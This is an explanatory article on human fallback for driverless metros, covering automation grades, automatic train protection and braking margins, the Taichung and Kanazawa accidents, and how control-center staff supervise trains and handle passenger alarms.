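# Human Fallback on Driverless Metros: Control Centers, Roving Staff and Recovery from Failure

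## What an unattended metro is and how it came about

An unattended metro is an urban railway whose trains can carry passengers without any of the operator's staff on board. Computers start each train, drive it, stop it at the platforms and work its doors. People still run the line, some from a control center, where they supervise all the trains, the power supply, the stations and the passenger calls, and others by moving among the stations and trains. Kobe in Japan opened the first such line in 1981. Sixty cities had at least one by the end of 2023, and every operator still keeps people on call in case a train or a whole line stops.

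A train with no staff aboard normally leaves a station without any employee making a decision. Its doors close, along with the platform-edge doors if the station has them, and sensors confirm that every door is shut, secured and clear of obstruction. The equipment also checks that no emergency alarm is outstanding and that nothing is in the gap beside the train or on the track ahead. The train can leave only when the signaling system has given it permission to move and the on-board computer has returned a positive confirmation. Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, sets out these conditions in *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024). If a detector finds an obstacle while any part of the train is still alongside the platform, the train makes an emergency stop and an alarm goes off in the control room.

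A controller with the authority to intervene in train running sits in that room. Under the British principles, an emergency alarm should bring the camera pictures from the affected train or platform straight onto the controller's screen. Passengers in every car and the controller should be able to speak to each other.

The 2024 principles supplement the regulator's general principles for railway safety, which it wrote mainly for lines with human drivers and signallers, by adding factors to consider when passenger trains run unattended. The digital system as a whole must be at least as safe, for passengers and staff, as a railway with drivers and signallers. Operators must assess how far a driver, an attendant or the system alone performs each function of train operation. The regulator also asks them to consider what drivers do that isn't formally listed as a function, such as noticing a track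 defect or severe weather, or responding to the behaviour of people on the train.

### The Grades of Automation

Rail engineers sort metros by Grade of Automation (GoA), a scale from 0 to 4 that shows which train-running functions staff perform and which technical systems perform. The scale comes from IEC 62267, the international safety standard for automated urban railways. At GoA0 a driver runs on sight, much as on a street tram. At GoA1 a driver still drives, but technical systems secure the route, keep trains apart and partly supervise speed. The table summarizes the three higher grades from the standard, as reproduced by the Office of Rail and Road.

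| Function | GoA2 | GoA3 | GoA4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route, safe separation, safe speed | System | System | System |
| Acceleration and braking | Staff | System | System |
| Avoiding collisions with obstacles and people on the track | Staff | System | System |
| Doors, injuries at the platform gap, safe conditions for starting | Staff | Staff or system | System |
| Putting the train into and out of service, supervising its status | Staff | Staff | System |
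| Diagnosing faults, detecting fire and derailment, handling emergencies | Staff | Staff | System and/or control-center staff |

"Staff" in the table means that staff are responsible for a task, though a note allows technical systems to do the work for them. This resolves an apparent conflict with the shorter version of the scale published by UITP, the international association of public transport. In its *World Report on Metro Automation 2018*, starting and stopping are already automatic at GoA2. Both versions can describe a typical GoA2 line, where the driver closes the doors and presses a button, the equipment drives the train to the next station, and the driver watches the track and is responsible for what happens.

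In GoA3, unlike GoA2, no driver has to watch the track from the front of the train, so technical systems must either detect people and objects on the rails or keep them off the line. An employee still travels on the train to take it into and out of service and deal with emergencies, and may also work the doors.

At GoA4, or unattended train operation, staff on board no longer do those remaining jobs either, and automation extends to the depot. On Line 8 of the Tianjin metro in northern China, which opened in November 2026, trains power up, leave the depot, run, stop and open their doors without staff action, according to the Xinhua news agency report *越来越多中国城市应用全自动无人驾驶地铁* (毛 and 包, 2026). 毛 and 包 also report that trains on Wuhan's Line 5 go through an automatic washing plant after the day's service and then shut down for the night.

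The last row of the table, on emergencies, matters most for human fallback. At GoA4 the system alone handles every other function, but emergencies are handled by the system "and/or staff in Operational Control Centre", in the wording that the Office of Rail and Road reproduces. Human fallback is therefore part of the definition of the highest grade, and a line with a full control room still meets it. The "and/or" also allows a purely technical response, so the standard does not strictly require a person. The British principles go further. For instance, after obstacle detection has stopped a train, the train should continue only when an authorized and competent person has recorded the suspected cause, how it was resolved and that it is safe to go on. UITP's shorter table describes operation during a disruption at GoA4 only as "Automatic". This overstates the standard and will mislead anyone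 who reads only that table about what these railways do when something breaks.

A grade also describes what a line can do, which may differ from how its trains are staffed on a given day. UITP counts a line as fully automated if it was designed to run without staff aboard, and treats the absence of a driver's cabin as a defining characteristic. Tianjin's Line 8 fits the first part of that description better than the second. A photograph in Xinhua's *Tianjin Metro Line 8 and its extension line officially start initial operation* (2026) shows a staff member in a driver's cab, monitoring the train on opening day. This is attended GoA4, in which the operator puts staff on trains even though the line can run unattended. London's Docklands Light Railway has had a similar mismatch since 1987. It was designed to be capable of unattended operation, but the regulator nominally classes it as GoA3.

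### The parts of the control system

Several separate systems replace the driver. The safety system is automatic train protection, which enforces limits on speed, separation and route, and brakes the train if it violates one. The most important limit is the movement authority, which is permission from the signaling system to run up to a stated point. The point may be a safe margin behind the train in front, or short of a junction where the route is not yet locked. The signaling system moves the point forward as the line ahead clears. If the point is not moved forward, the train must stop before reaching it.

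Automatic driving, which engineers usually call automatic train operation, does a driver's routine work of pulling away, holding a speed, and braking so that the doors line up with the right spot on the platform. It works within the limits that the protection system enforces. A fault in automatic driving can cause a rough ride or leave a train standing a meter past its mark, but if the fault pushes the train over its speed limit, the protection system applies the brakes.

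The supervision software sits above both. It compares the trains' positions with the timetable, requests routes, holds a train at a platform when the one ahead is late, and shows the whole line to the controllers. Controllers use this software for most of what they do to a moving train. The signaling system grants movement authority only when its own safety checks pass, so a controller's mistaken request will normally lead to a refusal and a delay. This safeguard works only if the protection system is working and has the train's position. When a train has failed, one or both of these conditions may not be met.

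Most newer lines send this data by radio. In communications-based train control (CBTC), equipment on the train works out the train's position and transmits it to computers beside the track, which calculate how far the train may go and send that limit back. UITP found that CBTC was used on 72% of the world's fully automated metro length at the end of 2018, and on 87% of the length opened in the preceding decade.

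Platform screen doors line the platform edge and open only when a train is correctly stopped behind them. They keep people and luggage off the track in stations, where a driver would otherwise have to watch for them. In 2018, 77% of stations on fully automated lines had them. The other common solution is a detection system that stops trains when something enters the track area. Between stations, the protection is largely physical. UITP defines a metro as running on an exclusive right-of-way, which in practice means tunnels, viaducts and fences, with no road crossings. Trains can run safely without a driver watching the track partly because the line is built to keep nearly everyone off it.

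### From small new lines to old trunk routes

The early lines were newly built and mostly small. Lille in northern France followed Kobe in 1983, with short trains at close intervals and platform doors at every station. Vancouver's SkyTrain entered regular service in 1986, largely on viaducts and with open platforms, so the two most influential early systems differed in how they treated the platform edge. Short trains suited automation because a driver's wage is spread over fewer passengers.

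Paris Line 14 opened in 1998 and brought full automation to one of the world's busiest metros, with much larger trains than Lille's. Copenhagen followed in 2002 with a network that has been driverless from the start. It has since grown to four lines and 44 stations and carried 135 million passengers in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Singapore transport operator ComfortDelGro to operate Copenhagen Metro* (2026). Singapore opened its North East Line, an underground line with high-capacity trains, in 2003. According to UITP, the technology started on low-capacity lines, but by 2018 three quarters of the world's automated metro line length ran trains for more than 300 passengers.

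To convert an old line, the operator has to replace the signaling, and usually the trains, while the public keeps using the railway. Nuremberg converted a line in 2009, and Paris finished converting Line 1, its oldest, in 2012. At the end of 2018, seven European cities, including Glasgow, Lyon and Vienna, had confirmed conversions for the following decade. UITP expected these conversions together to supply less than 7% of the coming growth, and attributed the small share to the difficulty of working on a line in service. The upgrade of Glasgow's nineteenth-century subway, meant to make unattended running possible, included a new automated signaling system, control center, trains and platform-edge barriers.

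Most of the growth has come from new lines in Asia and the Gulf. Dubai opened its metro on September 9, 2009. Gulf News' *List* ranks Riyadh's network, which has six automated lines, 85 stations and 176 km of route, as the world's longest driverless metro. In Sydney, driverless trains have been able to run 66 km from Bankstown to Tallawong without a break since October 30, 2026, according to Xinhua's *New Sydney rail line opens to commuters* (2026).

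China started late, opening its first fully automated line with domestic technology, Beijing's Yanfang line, in December 2017. By June 30, 2026, 25 mainland cities had 71 fully automated lines totaling 2,073.80 km, according to *2026 年上半年中国内地城轨交通线路概况* (2026) by the China Association of Metros (CAMET). Of that length, 1,925.20 km ran at GoA4. Every fully automated section that opened in the first half of 2026 was GoA4, and these sections made up about 45% of the mainland's new urban rail in that period.

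### How much unattended line there is

The worldwide total is less certain than the Chinese one. In 2000 there were 205 km of GoA4 line in 13 cities. UITP counted 1,026 km in 42 cities at the end of 2018, about 7% of all metro length. Railway Technology reported that the first 500 km took 29 years to build and the second 500 km only eight. UITP expected the 2018 total to triple by 2023, but its *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) lists 2,279 km in 60 cities at the end of that year, a little more than double the 2018 total and 11% of all metro length.

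Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030* cites a second, much lower count for 2023, also from UITP. The study, done with the consultancy Roland Berger, found 1,686 km of GoA4 line and forecast more than 3,400 km by 2030. Neither publication explains the difference of almost 600 km, though some of it could come from different choices about which light metros, monorails and people movers to include. Growth rates are best calculated from figures in the same series.

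The only worldwide figure for 2025 comes from RATP Dev, a commercial operator of automated metros. Its 2026 study, *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, puts the network at more than 2,300 km, and its regional figures add up to 2,375 km. The study allots China 1,000 km, but the year-end count by the Chinese association CAMET, *2025 年中国内地城轨交通线路概况* (2026), lists 1,827.82 km at GoA4 on December 31, 2025. Replacing RATP Dev's figure for China with CAMET's raises the world total to roughly 3,200 km. This total is crude because CAMET counts all urban rail, not only metros, but it is probably closer to the truth than 2,300 km. It would also mean that the world had come close to the 2030 forecast about five years early, although that forecast started from the lower of the two counts for 2023.

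Unattended running has become the usual choice for new lines. The Effective Transit Alliance's *No Need to Wait*, which argues for an automated line in New York, reports that 73% of new rapid transit lines without level crossings were automated in 2025. RATP Dev likewise calls driverless operation "increasingly the baseline choice" for new-build projects. Both organizations have an interest in promoting automation, but the Chinese figures show the same pattern. In its study, RATP Dev also expects such lines to still need people for control center supervision, maintenance engineering, cybersecurity, and helping passengers in stations.

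## How the train protects itself without waiting for a person

On an unattended metro, equipment has to handle the dangers that develop in seconds, while the people supervising usually have minutes to act. When the equipment lacks information it needs, it stops the train. Standing still is a metro train's safe state, the condition it falls back to when something fails. The signaling keeps other trains from running into it, and the passengers inside are normally out of danger while staff find out what went wrong.

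### From movement authority to emergency brake

In radio-based signaling (CBTC), computers continuously recalculate each train's movement authority, which is how far it may travel. This distance shrinks as the train approaches a stationary train ahead. The equipment uses it to calculate the maximum permitted speed at each position, which engineers draw as a falling braking curve. If a fault in automatic driving makes the train exceed that speed, automatic train protection cuts the motors and applies the emergency brake without first exchanging messages with the control center.

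The curve has to leave enough room for the train to stop when several things go wrong at once. Rail Engineer's *Demystifying the safe braking model* explains the calculation, which follows the CBTC standard IEEE 1474.1 and divides the stop into phases. At first the train is still accelerating, perhaps because automatic driving has failed, while the protection equipment detects the violation and shuts off the motors. The brakes then build up pressure, and the train slows at its full emergency rate only after they have done so.

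Engineers assume the lowest full emergency braking rate they can count on after one plausible failure, such as the loss of the brakes on one bogie, the wheeled frame under a car. They also assume a coefficient of grip between wheel and rail, typically 0.1 to 0.14. At 0.1, a train on level track can't slow at much more than 1 m/s² even if every wheel brakes. Grip in a tunnel is usually good enough, but outdoors it can fall much lower. When it does, operators reduce ordinary braking from a typical 0.8 m/s² to perhaps 0.4 m/s², so that trains start slowing earlier and are less likely to trigger the emergency brake. Britain's Office of Rail and Road expects an unattended system to detect slippery conditions and alert the controllers.

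The position recorded for each train is also slightly wrong. A train calculates its position by counting wheel revolutions between fixed reference points on the track, so a worn or slipping wheel introduces an error, and the train has moved on by the time its report arrives. The calculation therefore puts the following train as far forward as it could be and the train ahead as far back as it could be. According to Rail Engineer, engineers on some railways must also allow for the train ahead setting off in the wrong direction. They repeat the calculation every 2 to 10 m along the line for a range of speeds. At 2 m intervals, a 10 km line has about 5,000 calculation points in each direction.

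### What a remote person's reaction would add

Suppose a train is running at 80 km/h, or 22.2 m/s, and brakes at a steady 1 m/s². Its braking distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the braking rate, or about 247 m. It also travels about 22 m for every second before the brakes take hold. The table adds 1.5 seconds for the equipment to react, and 5 seconds for a person in a control center to notice a danger and send a stop command. These delays are assumed for this example.

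| Delay before braking | Distance run during the delay | Total stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 247 m |
| Equipment, 1.5 s | 33 m | 280 m |
| Remote person, 5 s | 111 m | 358 m |
| Remote person and equipment, 6.5 s | 144 m | 391 m |

The last row is the fair comparison with automatic braking, because a controller's command still has to pass through the equipment. The remote stop takes 391 m, about 40% more than the automatic one. If the movement authority ended 280 m ahead, automatic protection would stop the train just in time, but a train that a controller stopped remotely would pass that point at about 54 km/h.

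Both stopping distances in the example are optimistic because they assume the train's speed stays constant during the delay. If the motors kept accelerating the train at 0.5 m/s² through the 1.5 seconds of equipment delay, the automatic stop would need about 18 m more. The five-second delay is especially optimistic for the controller, who would have to be looking at the right train at the right moment.

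### Doors, departures and unexpected stops

The conditions for leaving a platform work as interlocks, meaning the train can't move until the equipment has verified each one. Interlocks also control the doors on arrival. Under the British principles, the doors can open in normal service only if the train is stationary and correctly positioned, its brakes are applied, and the on-board system has confirmed that opening is safe.

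A blocked door reopens and then starts to close again. If it fails to close after a set number of attempts, the controllers receive an alarm and the doors stay open until an authorized person resets them. That person must make the same record as after an obstacle stop, and can't simply overrule the sensors. While a door remains obstructed or unproven, the Office of Rail and Road rules out any reset that would let the train move, "either automatically or by human intervention".

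A train that has stopped between stations needs a new confirmation from its on-board system before it can restart, even if the signaling already permits it to move. If the confirmation doesn't arrive within a set time, the operator must treat the train as "failed in service" and start its recovery procedure. Staff take over at this point, when the train is already stationary.

Two of the British rules leave some room for urgent human action. If passengers force a door open during the journey, the train must make an emergency stop and the power supply must discharge. If a train detects that it has derailed, it must brake itself. In both cases the controllers receive an alert so that other approaching trains can be stopped promptly, "either automatically or by controllers". Stopping those trains can matter as much as stopping the first one, because a derailed train may block the neighboring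 track and passengers may climb down onto it. A line that relies on controllers to stop the other trains depends on how fast they react.

If a passenger sounds an alarm while the train is still partly alongside the platform, the train stops at once. If the train is farther along the line, it keeps moving, because someone who has collapsed is easier to treat at a platform than in a tunnel. The system alerts the controllers, who direct the train to the next suitable stopping point or station, where help can reach it.

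### Obstacles on the track

The British rules on obstacles ahead are less strict than those on doors. A train should be able to detect anything in its path and brake automatically, but only where safety requires it and "so far as is reasonably practicable". The detection range should increase with speed so that braking starts early enough. The train in the example above would need to detect obstacles at least 280 m along the track, including around curves. Many lines rely instead on physical barriers and platform intrusion detectors, and station staff have to deal with the detectors' false alarms.

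If a line has been idle for more than 24 hours, the Office of Rail and Road requires a run over the whole line before unattended trains carry passengers again. When an empty automatic train makes this run, it must go slowly enough for its own detector to stop it before it reaches an obstacle. The rule implies that at normal speed a detector may not pick up an obstacle early enough for the train to stop in time.

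A crane accident in Taichung, Taiwan, exposed that weakness on May 10, 2023. At 12:27:03 pm, the boom fell from a construction site onto the elevated Green Line near Feng-le Park station. A train left the station 26 seconds later. Two seconds after that, a platform security guard waved to the attendant on board, who didn't understand the signal. The train hit the boom at 12:27:46. The Taipei Times (2023) took this timeline from a report by the Taiwan Transportation Safety Board. One passenger died and 15 people were injured.

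The automated line's protection system could not detect the boom in time. Each train had a 2 m detection pole at the front, which triggered the emergency brake only when it touched something, according to an earlier article in the Taipei Times (2023). People therefore had to stop the train within 15 seconds of the guard's wave. The operator's chief of operations said that stopping it took about 20 seconds, whether from the control center or with the on-board emergency brake.

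The safety board found in its full report that emergency stop buttons on the platforms might have prevented the collision, according to FTV News' *Transport board releases report on deadly Taichung MRT accident* (2024). Under the British principles, pressing a platform alarm holds a train standing at the platform, without waiting for a controller. The boom had lain on the track for 26 seconds before the train departed, so someone could have pressed a button in time. The Taichung operator made a different change within days. It now leaves the emergency driving panels on its trains open at all times, rather than only in strong winds, so that attendants can stop a train more easily, the Taipei Times (2023) reported. This saves the attendant a few seconds, but someone still has to see the obstacle and recognize it.

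### When a train loses contact

A train under radio-based control needs constantly updated information. If messages to the train stop arriving, it may not go past the last point it was cleared to reach. If the train's own position reports stop, the signaling can't safely let the train behind come close, because the exact distance between them is unknown. The equipment stops trains in both cases.

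The Singapore Ministry of Transport's *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Chee Hong Tat to Parliamentary Questions* describes how a train on the automated Circle Line stopped itself on February 11, 2025. At around 8:15 am, a signaling fault briefly cut communication between the train and the trackside equipment. The train braked to a stop, as its safety rules required, without needing anyone to diagnose the fault first. Two days later, the transport authority reported that the fault had caused a power trip, but further investigation found that no power trip had occurred.

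Safe stops can still make a line unreliable. From August 2016, trains on the same line repeatedly lost contact with the base stations and halted, once causing heavy disruption in a peak hour. Each halt protected passengers from a collision but left staff with a stationary train to move. Data scientists found the cause by working with several government agencies, according to *The Passion of Data-driven Policy*, published by GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency.

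### A gap in the protection at Kanazawa

All these safeguards depend on the equipment detecting that something is wrong. Unattended trains have hit the end of the track at two Japanese terminuses when the equipment did not stop them. On October 5, 1993, a train on Osaka's Nanko Port Town Line overran its stopping point at Suminoekoen station and struck the buffer, injuring 215 people, according to the Japanese transport ministry's list of serious accidents, *重大な人的被害を生じた運転事故（昭和63年以降）*. Japan Today's *Driverless trains back on track in Yokohama with drivers* reports that investigators blamed a system glitch, a description too vague to show what failed.

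Much more is known about the second accident, on June 1, 2019, on the Kanazawa Seaside Line in Yokohama. The 10.8 km line has run trains without onboard staff since 1994. A five-car train due to leave the Shin-Sugita terminus at 20:15 set off in the wrong direction, ran about 24 m and hit the buffer at 25 km/h. The collision injured 17 of the 25 passengers, 12 of them seriously. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) traced the accident to a broken cable and a design that concealed the break.

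Two cables carried the direction command to the train's motor controllers. A live F cable meant outbound and a live R cable meant inbound. If both were live, the train's protection operated. If neither was live, the motor controllers kept the last direction in memory. The F cable had probably been touching the bare steel edge of the car's structure since the car was built in 2013, and vibration gradually wore through the insulation.

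The cable broke earlier that evening, during an outbound trip. The train continued because the motor controllers still had the outbound direction stored, and it returned normally because the R cable was intact. The short circuit was too brief to trip the 15 A circuit breaker, which also supplied the motor controllers. The Board concluded that a 5 A breaker serving only the direction cables would very likely have tripped, applied the emergency brake and prevented the accident.

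At Shin-Sugita, the ground equipment commanded the outbound direction at 20:14:40, and the train confirmed it one second later. The confirmation was false because it came from the cables that select which end of the train is the front, not from the F and R cables, which carry the direction to the motor controllers. The designers had originally planned to report the state of the F and R cables. They changed this because a train that slightly overshoots its mark at a platform backs up, which reverses the F and R commands but leaves the front of the train the same. The ground equipment would have treated that as an error. With the change, the check could succeed even when the motor controllers had received no direction.

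The train received its command to depart at 20:14:55 and started moving at 20:14:57. Because neither direction cable was live, the motor controllers used their stored direction, which was inbound, toward the buffer. The on-board protection included a function to detect reverse running, but its supplier had designed it for trains that roll back slowly on a slope. It compared the wheels' rotation with the direction on the F or R cable, so it didn't operate when neither cable was live.

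The other protections didn't stop the train either. It never reached the 40 km/h speed limit. The signaling would brake an overrunning train on a section of track at the end of the line, but the active antenna was in the car farthest from the buffer and was still 86 mm short of that section when the train struck the buffer. The event recorder shows a speed of 25 km/h and an emergency brake command at 20:15:05, but the finer data show that the command came just after the impact.

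Two controllers were watching all the line's trains and stations that evening. They had no warning before the train departed. They learned of the accident from an indication that the emergency brake had operated and from a passenger, who called to say that the train had run backward and people seemed to be hurt. Station staff also called. The controllers then stopped every other train.

Faster controllers could hardly have prevented the collision, because the train moved for only about eight seconds before it hit the buffer. Even if a controller had noticed the first movement, the delays from the braking example mean the brakes would have taken hold after 6.5 seconds, with the train moving at roughly 20 km/h and less than 10 m of track left. Stopping from that speed at 1 m/s² takes about 16 m, so the train would still have hit the buffer, though more gently.

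After the train stopped, the control center asked the station at 20:17 to arrange an ambulance, and station staff were on the train by 20:18. They let passengers out through a platform gate that happened to line up with a door of the first car. The ambulance crew arrived at 20:30, and rescuers had brought out all the injured by 20:56. Human fallback worked as it normally does once a train has stopped, but it could not make up for protection that had no means of detecting the danger.

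### What the designers missed and what changed

A driver might have made a difference. The Japan Transport Safety Board notes that the crew of a staffed train is expected to notice if it runs backward and to brake, whereas an unattended system has to detect this itself. *Accident investigation of an automated guideway transit running in reverse* (Ishida and Yamamoto, 2022) attributes the accident basically to a motor control system modeled on earlier trains with drivers. The designers removed the driver without fully replacing the driver's role in noticing such a fault.

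The components had good records elsewhere. On ordinary Japanese trains, the command to apply power generally reaches the motors only if a direction command is present. The line's older trains sent the two commands separately, but their motor controllers had no direction memory, so a broken cable would have kept the trains from moving. The new trains also sent the commands separately, but their controllers had a direction memory. The operator and the manufacturer held 32 design review meetings without noticing the hazard. The operator thought the manufacturer was responsible for the whole train, while the manufacturer thought the suppliers were responsible for the safety of their own devices.

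Japan's six other operators of unattended lines already used a better check. They compared several sources of information about direction, and their trains did not move if the sources conflicted.

Trains on the Kanazawa line resumed running three days after the accident, with drivers in control and about 60% of the usual number in service. Before automatic running resumed, the operator changed the design so that the confirmation sent to the ground comes from the F and R cables, and trains can't rely on memory to set their direction. The motors now receive power only when exactly one of the two cables is live. If the train moves while both are dead, the emergency brake comes on. The operator also removed the relay that let trains back up to correct their stopping position, and added protection where cables run close to the car's structure.

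The transport ministry brought all seven operators together to work on preventing similar accidents. It found no similar motor control problem on the other lines, but in July 2019 it told the operators to analyze brake failure, another serious risk, by working backward from the accident to every fault that could cause it.

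## What control-center staff do

On most shifts, controllers adjust the train service, answer passengers, watch the equipment and decide whether trains that have stopped automatically may continue. They seldom have to act as urgently as the two at Kanazawa, who stopped all the other trains after the collision.

### The desks

*ROCC and Role* (Abbott, 2019), a framework for planning rail control centers, counts train control, traction power, station equipment, communications and security among a center's main functions. In a large center, each of these may have its own desk.

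Staff at the traffic desk use the supervision software to hold trains, reroute them or take them out of service. Control-center staff must also monitor the condition of the trains. The Office of Rail and Road expects safety-critical faults on a train to appear in the control center automatically. The controller decides, under the operator's rules, whether to withdraw the train at the next opportunity or to stop it at once and arrange help for the passengers.

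Staff at the power desk can see which sections of track are live and switch them off, for example before anyone walks along the line. They or a colleague may also look after tunnel fans, pumps, elevators and fire detectors. Power desk staff have to work closely with the traffic desk, because a train can't drive out of a section that has lost power. In the most integrated centers, software sends notice of each power cut directly to the signaling system. Where the systems only share a room, staff do much of this coordination themselves, and Abbott warns that such a center can amount to "multiple silos in the one room".

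Staff at the passenger desk answer calls from trains and platforms, make announcements and watch the cameras, which are also used for security. A shift supervisor is responsible for the whole room.

On a small network, one person may cover several of these functions. Copenhagen's control room has only three jobs, according to Metro Service's *Working in the Control Room*: traffic controller, passenger information operator and supervisor. Metro Service runs the trains and the control room around the clock. Its traffic controllers manage the trains and other technical systems, coordinate contractors working on the metro, and keep the roving attendants informed, according to Metro Service's *Traffic Controller*. The information operators make announcements and answer the call points. They also monitor the track, the stations and some of the equipment, according to Metro Service's *Passenger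 Information Operator*.

New traffic controllers in Copenhagen train for about five months. They need a high-school education, a satisfactory logic test result and medical authorization from the Danish rail authority, but Metro Service doesn't list railway experience as a requirement. The job description for information operators lists three months of training, while the company's careers site lists six weeks.

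The Paris operator RATP selected drivers from its other lines to become controllers on Line 14, according to *Les vertus silencieuses du management de la ligne 14* (Dunant, 2008), a talk by the line's director at the time. Engineers testing the new line had struggled to get trains to run smoothly, and the former drivers solved most of the problems within days of arriving in the control center. This is a manager's recollection, but it suggests that driving experience helped people supervise driverless trains.

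### How many trains each person watches

In 2008, a control-center shift on Line 14 had a principal controller and one or two assistants. *Keeping people on track is RATP's raison d'etre* (Spencer, 2018) describes a Line 1 control room with three controllers and a fourth employee for passenger information. They had 32 screens and access to 600 cameras. In Copenhagen, at least five people were on duty at peak times, according to *Copenhagen Metro* (Cox, 2014), an account by the operations manager of the metro's development company.

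| Line and year | People in the control center | Trains | Trains per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Line 14, 2008 (Dunant) | 2–3 | About 16 (estimate) | 5–8 |
| Paris Line 1, 2018 (Spencer) | 4, including 3 controllers | 49 at peak | 12, or 16 per controller |
| Copenhagen, 2014 (Cox) | At least 5 at peak | Fleet of 34 | At most 7 |

The Line 14 estimate assumes a 9 km line, trains averaging 40 km/h including stops, and one train every 100 seconds. It leaves out trains turning around at the ends. The Copenhagen figure counts everyone in the control room, so each traffic controller there probably had more than seven trains to watch. Each controller on Line 1 was responsible for about 16 trains, the most of the three.

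These figures predate the expansion of Line 14 and of Copenhagen's network. Line 14 has grown from 9 to 28 km and received a new train control system in 2024, according to RATP Group's *Vous faciliter la ville avec le métro automatique* (2025).

Even a small control room needs many more staff than are on duty at any one time. Copenhagen employed about 30 control-room staff to have five on duty at peak times. Dunant estimated that Line 14 needed 20 to 25 controllers, or about 45 once their other duties out on the line were included. For Line 1, which was yet to be automated, Dunant expected about 60 controllers, compared with some 300 drivers.

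### Adjusting the service

Controllers can hold a train at a platform, have it skip a station, or put another train into service. A poor decision usually causes delays rather than danger. But during an emergency at a station, a train that stops there could put its passengers in danger, so the British principles require controllers to be able to stop trains before the station or run them through it.

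In 2008, Line 14 ran a train every 100 seconds in the morning peak, or 36 an hour in each direction. The system could have run one every 85 seconds, or about 42 an hour. At the nominal load of 722 passengers per train, that would have raised capacity from about 26,000 to 30,600 passengers an hour each way, but it would have taken about 18% more trains, which the line didn't have. Dunant said the controllers sometimes came close to the minimum interval when demand required it.

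Adding trains can also move the crowding elsewhere. During the disruption of autumn 2007, trains carried far more than 722 passengers, and Dunant described how hard it was to receive 1,000 people every 90 seconds at stations such as Châtelet. RATP consulted its other lines when making decisions about extra trains because the effects spread across the network.

Controllers can also adjust the service to make room for maintenance. Copenhagen's metro never closes, so at night its controllers can take one of the two tracks out of use and run trains in both directions on the other, about 15 minutes apart. Cox says driverless operation makes this change quick and easy because the controllers don't have to rearrange drivers' shifts.

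### Answering passengers

Without a driver on the train, passengers need another way to reach staff. The automation of Line 1 brought call buttons in the trains and information staff in the control center, according to Île-de-France Mobilités (2012), the region's transport authority. The line's managing director, Guillaume Bougeard, told Spencer that passengers know there is no driver and want precise information about their own situation when something goes wrong. One control-center employee has to meet all these expectations and can talk with only one caller at a time, although an announcement can reach hundreds of people at once.

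Cameras help staff judge what a caller is describing. Siemens, which equipped Line 14, says staff there can watch live video of the scene of a call on any running train. In 2007, Copenhagen's three-car trains had one camera in each car, and station cameras covered every corner of the platforms, according to Metro Magazine's *Copenhagen's Metro*.

The British principles treat the loss of the intercom in even one car as a train fault that must raise an alarm. They also require the voice link to every car to keep working if the traction power or control system fails, for as long as the operator would need to deal with the worst incident it can foresee.

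### Authorizing a train to move again

After a protective stop, someone has to decide whether the danger has passed. A detector can register that it has touched or sensed something, but it usually can't distinguish a plastic bag from a person. The Office of Rail and Road therefore leaves the decision to an authorized person, who must first record the suspected cause, how it was resolved and that it is safe to continue.

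The rule covers obstacle stops, doors that won't close, and doors that someone has opened without authorization. A similar rule covers trains approaching a known fire in a station or tunnel. The person must record the suspected cause of the fire, and also that the fire poses no risk to the train and its passengers and that the train can safely go past it or through the smoke.

The cause need only be "suspected", so the rule doesn't require a full investigation before the train moves. The judgment must be written down, which prevents a controller from clearing an alarm with a single click and gives investigators a record to check later. The three-part rule doesn't require the person to be in the control center or to go to the train. A controller could rely on cameras if they showed enough, but would otherwise need a report from someone at the train.

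The rule is weak because one person can satisfy it alone, and after false alarms that person may expect another one. Cox reported that the equipment that detected people on the track at Copenhagen's above-ground stations was very sensitive to false activations, and that the metro was replacing it with platform gates at 12 stations. The gates would spare the controllers many of these decisions.

Two further British rules limit what controllers may allow. Trains may not keep running unattended where staff know or have good reason to suspect that a person is on the track. After an accident has closed a section, a competent person must declare it fit for use. The first train through may then run automatically, but only slowly enough for its obstacle detection to stop it in time.

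### One passenger alarm from start to finish

Suppose a passenger collapses on a Line 14 train in 2008, just after it leaves a station, and another passenger presses the alarm. The following sequence applies the British principles to that line and divides the work as Copenhagen does.

When a passenger raises an alarm, it sounds in the control center and pictures from the car appear on the screen. The information operator speaks to the caller and tries to find out whether the cause is an illness, a fight, a fire or a mistake. Meanwhile, the train keeps moving, and the traffic controller chooses where it should stop, normally the next station.

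Passengers would usually get help sooner if the train continued to the next station than if it stopped in the tunnel. The line's nine stations were a little over 1.1 km apart on average, so a train averaging 40 km/h would reach the next one in about 100 seconds. If it stopped halfway, a helper walking from either station at 1.5 m/s would need more than six minutes to reach it, and could set out only after the controllers had made the track safe. An ambulance crew would have the same walk and then have to carry the patient out along the tunnel.

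If the next station is full of smoke, or staff are evacuating it, the controller has to find another place for the train to stop. This is why the Office of Rail and Road refers to the next "suitable" point or station.

While the train is running, the controller sends a staff member to the platform and, if necessary, asks for an ambulance. The train arrives, opens its doors, and stays there because the alarm is still active. With trains 100 seconds apart, three more will come up behind it during a five-minute stop. The controller tries to hold each of these at a platform so that their passengers don't have to wait in a tunnel.

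Once the staff member reports that the patient is off the train, the controller resets the alarm. The British principles leave the conditions for this reset to the operator's rules and don't require the three-part record. After the train has passed its usual departure checks and left, the controller can release the trains behind it and begin to even out the gaps between trains.

If a passenger stops a train by pressing the alarm while the train is still partly at the platform, only a controller can release it. If someone presses a platform alarm when no train is at the platform, the next train comes in slowly enough for its detection system to stop it before it hits anything.

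### Quiet periods and sudden load

Dunant said that Line 14 needed little intervention outside peak hours. Control-center staff still had plenty to do, but the work could become routine enough to bore them. RATP therefore had its controllers alternate between several days in the control center and several days on the line, where they managed station staff and dealt with failed trains.

Research on main-line railways has found a similar problem. *Automation in Railway* (Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich, 2024) reviews work at the German Aerospace Center on how automation changes railway jobs. In eye-tracking studies, drivers using the European Train Control System, which displays signaling information in the cab, watched the display continuously and glanced at the track only a few times. Their job had largely become monitoring equipment. The researchers associate such work with monotony and fatigue,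 and recommend that drivers alternate between monitoring and manual driving during a shift.

They expect the same risk for remote train operators, who would supervise automated trains from a control center and take over when the automation fails. An operator who has been watching passively may suddenly have to understand a problem and act on it. Psychologists call this understanding of what is happening situational awareness. Too little information weakens it, and information scattered over many displays can overload the operator.

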